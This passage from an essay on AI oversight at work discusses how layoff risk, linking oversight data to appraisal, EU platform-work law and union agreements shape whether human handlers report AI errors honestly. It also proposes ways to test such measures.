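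Research outside AI offers better causal evidence that protection from dismissal encourages workers to contribute to innovation. Viral Acharya, Ramin Baghai and Krishnamurthy Subramanian (2014) compared American states that adopted laws against wrongful dismissal at different times. Innovation, measured by patents, rose after states adopted the laws, especially laws against firing in bad faith. This fits the idea that workers hold back when an employer could take what they have created and then dismiss them. But filing more patents is very different from rating AI outputs honestly, as claims handlers might be asked to do.

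Some employers have made such a promise for decades. In 1958, Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, adopted a formal policy of guaranteeing work to long-serving employees. It also promised not to cut a piece rate just because workers earned a lot from it. Fear of such cuts was the main reason Roy's machine operators hid how fast they could work. The company combined the guarantee with large bonuses and unusual working practices, so its long success doesn't show what the guarantee achieved alone.

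A promise of no layoffs is hard to believe when the employer has bought AI to save labour or plans to pay for it by cutting staff. Woollacott reports Gartner research on businesses with annual revenue of at least $250 million, in which 54% planned to fund AI through cost-cutting and reductions in sales and administrative staff. Seven in ten expected AI to reduce the number of those staff.

How far workers should believe a promise of no layoffs depends largely on how much it would cost to keep. Suppose the benefits agency has 40 handlers, each costing €40,000 a year, and four leave voluntarily every year. If the AI makes ten jobs unnecessary, the agency can avoid layoffs by not replacing those who leave. It will have ten handlers too many in the first year, six in the second and two in the third, which adds up to 18 extra years of pay, or €720,000. If the AI makes 30 jobs unnecessary, the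 surplus lasts eight years and costs 128 years of pay, or about €5.1 million. The handlers could reasonably believe the promise in the first case and doubt it in the second, even if the same director made it sincerely both times.

The agency's promise becomes less believable as the AI gets better. A handler could even make the promise easier to keep by ensuring that the AI never becomes good enough to replace 30 people. A more limited promise may work better. The agency could guarantee current handlers' jobs for three years in a written contract, describe the work they will do after the change, and promise that nothing they report or correct will be used to decide whom to dismiss.

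### Separating oversight from appraisal

People report more honestly when the report can't easily hurt them or a coworker. In a 1997 review of 22 studies, I. M. Jawahar and Charles Williams found that performance ratings used for decisions such as pay and promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings collected for research or staff development. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, the difference is half a point. The raters were judging workers and not AI systems, but the review measures how the use of a record changes its contents.

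In 2001, Denmark introduced a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for most kinds of mistake if they reported them promptly. Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to Naviair's Peter Majgård Nørbjerg. The law also made it an offence not to report, so the protection can't account for the whole increase. Still, such a large increase suggests that staff had known about many problems that were missing from the old records.

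A benefits agency could separate the two uses of its data by replacing handlers' names with codes before the quality team sees the data. A small unit outside the handlers' chain of command would hold the list matching codes to names. The unit could arrange training for a handler who keeps missing errors, and could identify a handler to managers only with strong evidence of deliberate falsification. The agency would also need to tell handlers exactly when the unit could identify them to managers.

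Announcing the separation isn't enough. Amazon told employees that their AI usage didn't count towards evaluations, but employees assumed that it did. In an office of forty, a manager may also recognise a handler by her cases if she takes all the claims from self-employed applicants. Some well-meant advice works against separation. Gartner suggests that companies use surveys and usage data to sort employees by their attitudes to AI, so that they can tailor training. This gives an employee who doesn't want to be classified as hostile a reason to distort her survey answers and her AI usage.

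A drawback of separation is that it protects handlers who approve everything without reading it as well as those who make honest mistakes. It also keeps managers from identifying and rewarding careful reviewers. The agency could reduce these problems by letting the independent unit confirm to managers that a handler meets a minimum standard, without disclosing her override rate.

### The Platform Work Directive

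The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, gives overseers some legal protection, but only for work arranged through digital platforms such as ride-hailing and food-delivery apps. Article 10 requires each platform to oversee the effects of decisions that its automated systems make or support. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate those effects with the involvement of workers' representatives and give them the results. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination at work or a violation of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which can include changing the system or stopping its use.

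Article 10 requires the people who do this oversight to have the competence, training and authority for it, including the authority to override automated decisions. The AI Act has a similar requirement, but Article 10 also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. It reserves certain decisions for humans, such as suspending or closing a worker's account.

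This directly addresses an overseer's fear of the consequences of disagreeing with the software. It would be harder to use against subtle penalties, such as a smaller bonus for an overseer whose overrides slow deliveries, because she would have to show that her oversight was the reason. Article 10 protects the people who exercise oversight for the platform, while couriers get different rights, including a right under Article 11 to an explanation and a human review of important decisions about them.

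EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many seem to have been unprepared. In August, Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech Republic had published a draft law by then, but expected its main provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month late. According to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026), the German government was still drafting its law in May and did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work. Arthur Cox's *A Practical Roadmap For Employer Compliance With The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reported in March that work on the Irish legislation had begun. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* said Hungary had not yet taken any steps.

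These delays matter because an EU directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country with no law in place, an overseer generally can't use Article 10 alone to sue a platform that punishes them for overriding its software. It is also too early to know whether the protection changes what overseers record.

The directive doesn't cover the housing-benefit handler. She has some protection under Article 87 of the AI Act, which applies the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. But if she tells the technical team that the AI keeps misreading payslips, that fault may not breach any law. Her employer would need to protect such reports itself, or agree with her union to do so.

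### Collective agreements

A collective agreement can make an employer's promises more credible, because a union can enforce them after the manager who made them has left. Without such an agreement, workers may have to rely on protest. Meta's employees protested the recording of their computers and won only pauses and exemptions.

South Korea's metalworkers gained a much stronger position on 27 November 2026, when the Korean Metal Workers' Union reached an agreement with the metal industry employers' association. Lee reports that a company must notify the union before it introduces AI into members' work processes or personnel management. If the union asks, the two sides must jointly examine the likely effects on jobs and working conditions. The company may then introduce the AI only after they have agreed on measures for employment, training, safety and personal data.

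The requirement to agree first lets workers object openly before anyone has a reason to resist covertly. Under the heading of personal data, for example, they could negotiate to keep oversight data separate from appraisal. Such talks are far from normal elsewhere in the country. In the survey of games workers that Lee cites, only 26.7% said unions and management were formally discussing AI. The metalworkers' clause is about a week old, so there is no evidence of its effects. A union could also use its power to delay a system that would benefit customers, or negotiate good severance terms and ignore how anyone checks the AI.

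In 2023, the Culinary Workers Union negotiated contracts with the large Las Vegas casino companies that require notice of new technology that affects jobs, and severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if technology or AI eliminates a worker's job. The companies don't need the union's consent to introduce the technology. A worker with ten years' service would get $20,000. If her job costs the casino $60,000 a year, the casino recovers that in four months, so the severance helps her but does little to prevent the job loss. It may make her less afraid that an AI system will succeed, but she would still be better off if it failed.

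Worker representation doesn't generally seem to keep technology out of workplaces. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini (2023) found that European workplaces with bodies representing employees were more likely to use advanced technologies such as robots and data analytics. The finding is a correlation, and it doesn't cover whether employees gave accurate information about the technology.

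### When more use is mistaken for better data

Most of the evidence for these measures concerns something other than oversight data.

| Measure | Evidence | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the output | Dietvorst and colleagues | Choice of the model, accuracy, satisfaction |
| A say in the change | Coch and French | Output and resignations |
| A say in oversight work | Faas and colleagues | Overseers' experience of the work |
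| Confidence in future roles | Lee, reporting Gartner | Use of AI |
| Separation from appraisal | Jawahar and Williams | Ratings of workers |
| Protection for reporters | Nørbjerg | Number of failure reports |
| Worker representation | Belloc and colleagues | Adoption of technology |

The studies of ratings and air traffic reports come closest because they looked at the records themselves, but neither involved AI or established how many of the records were correct.

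More use can even make the data worse. If a 24% rise in use of the housing-benefit system consisted of filler, the recorded failure rate would fall although the AI had not improved. The same rise would improve the records if it came from real work that handlers had previously done in private chatbots.

An agency could test a measure by introducing it in randomly chosen offices and giving all offices the same seeded cases before and after. If protecting handlers from blame makes their reviews more honest, they should reject more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the sound ones. The agency could also compare how many real failures handlers report with how many an independent audit finds.

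The employer would need to warn its director that a rise in reported AI failures might be a sign of success, because handlers who come to trust their employer may report more of them. Reports to Danish air traffic control, for example, rose 65-fold in a year without a matching rise in danger. A director who looks only at the total may decide to punish the offices with the most reports.
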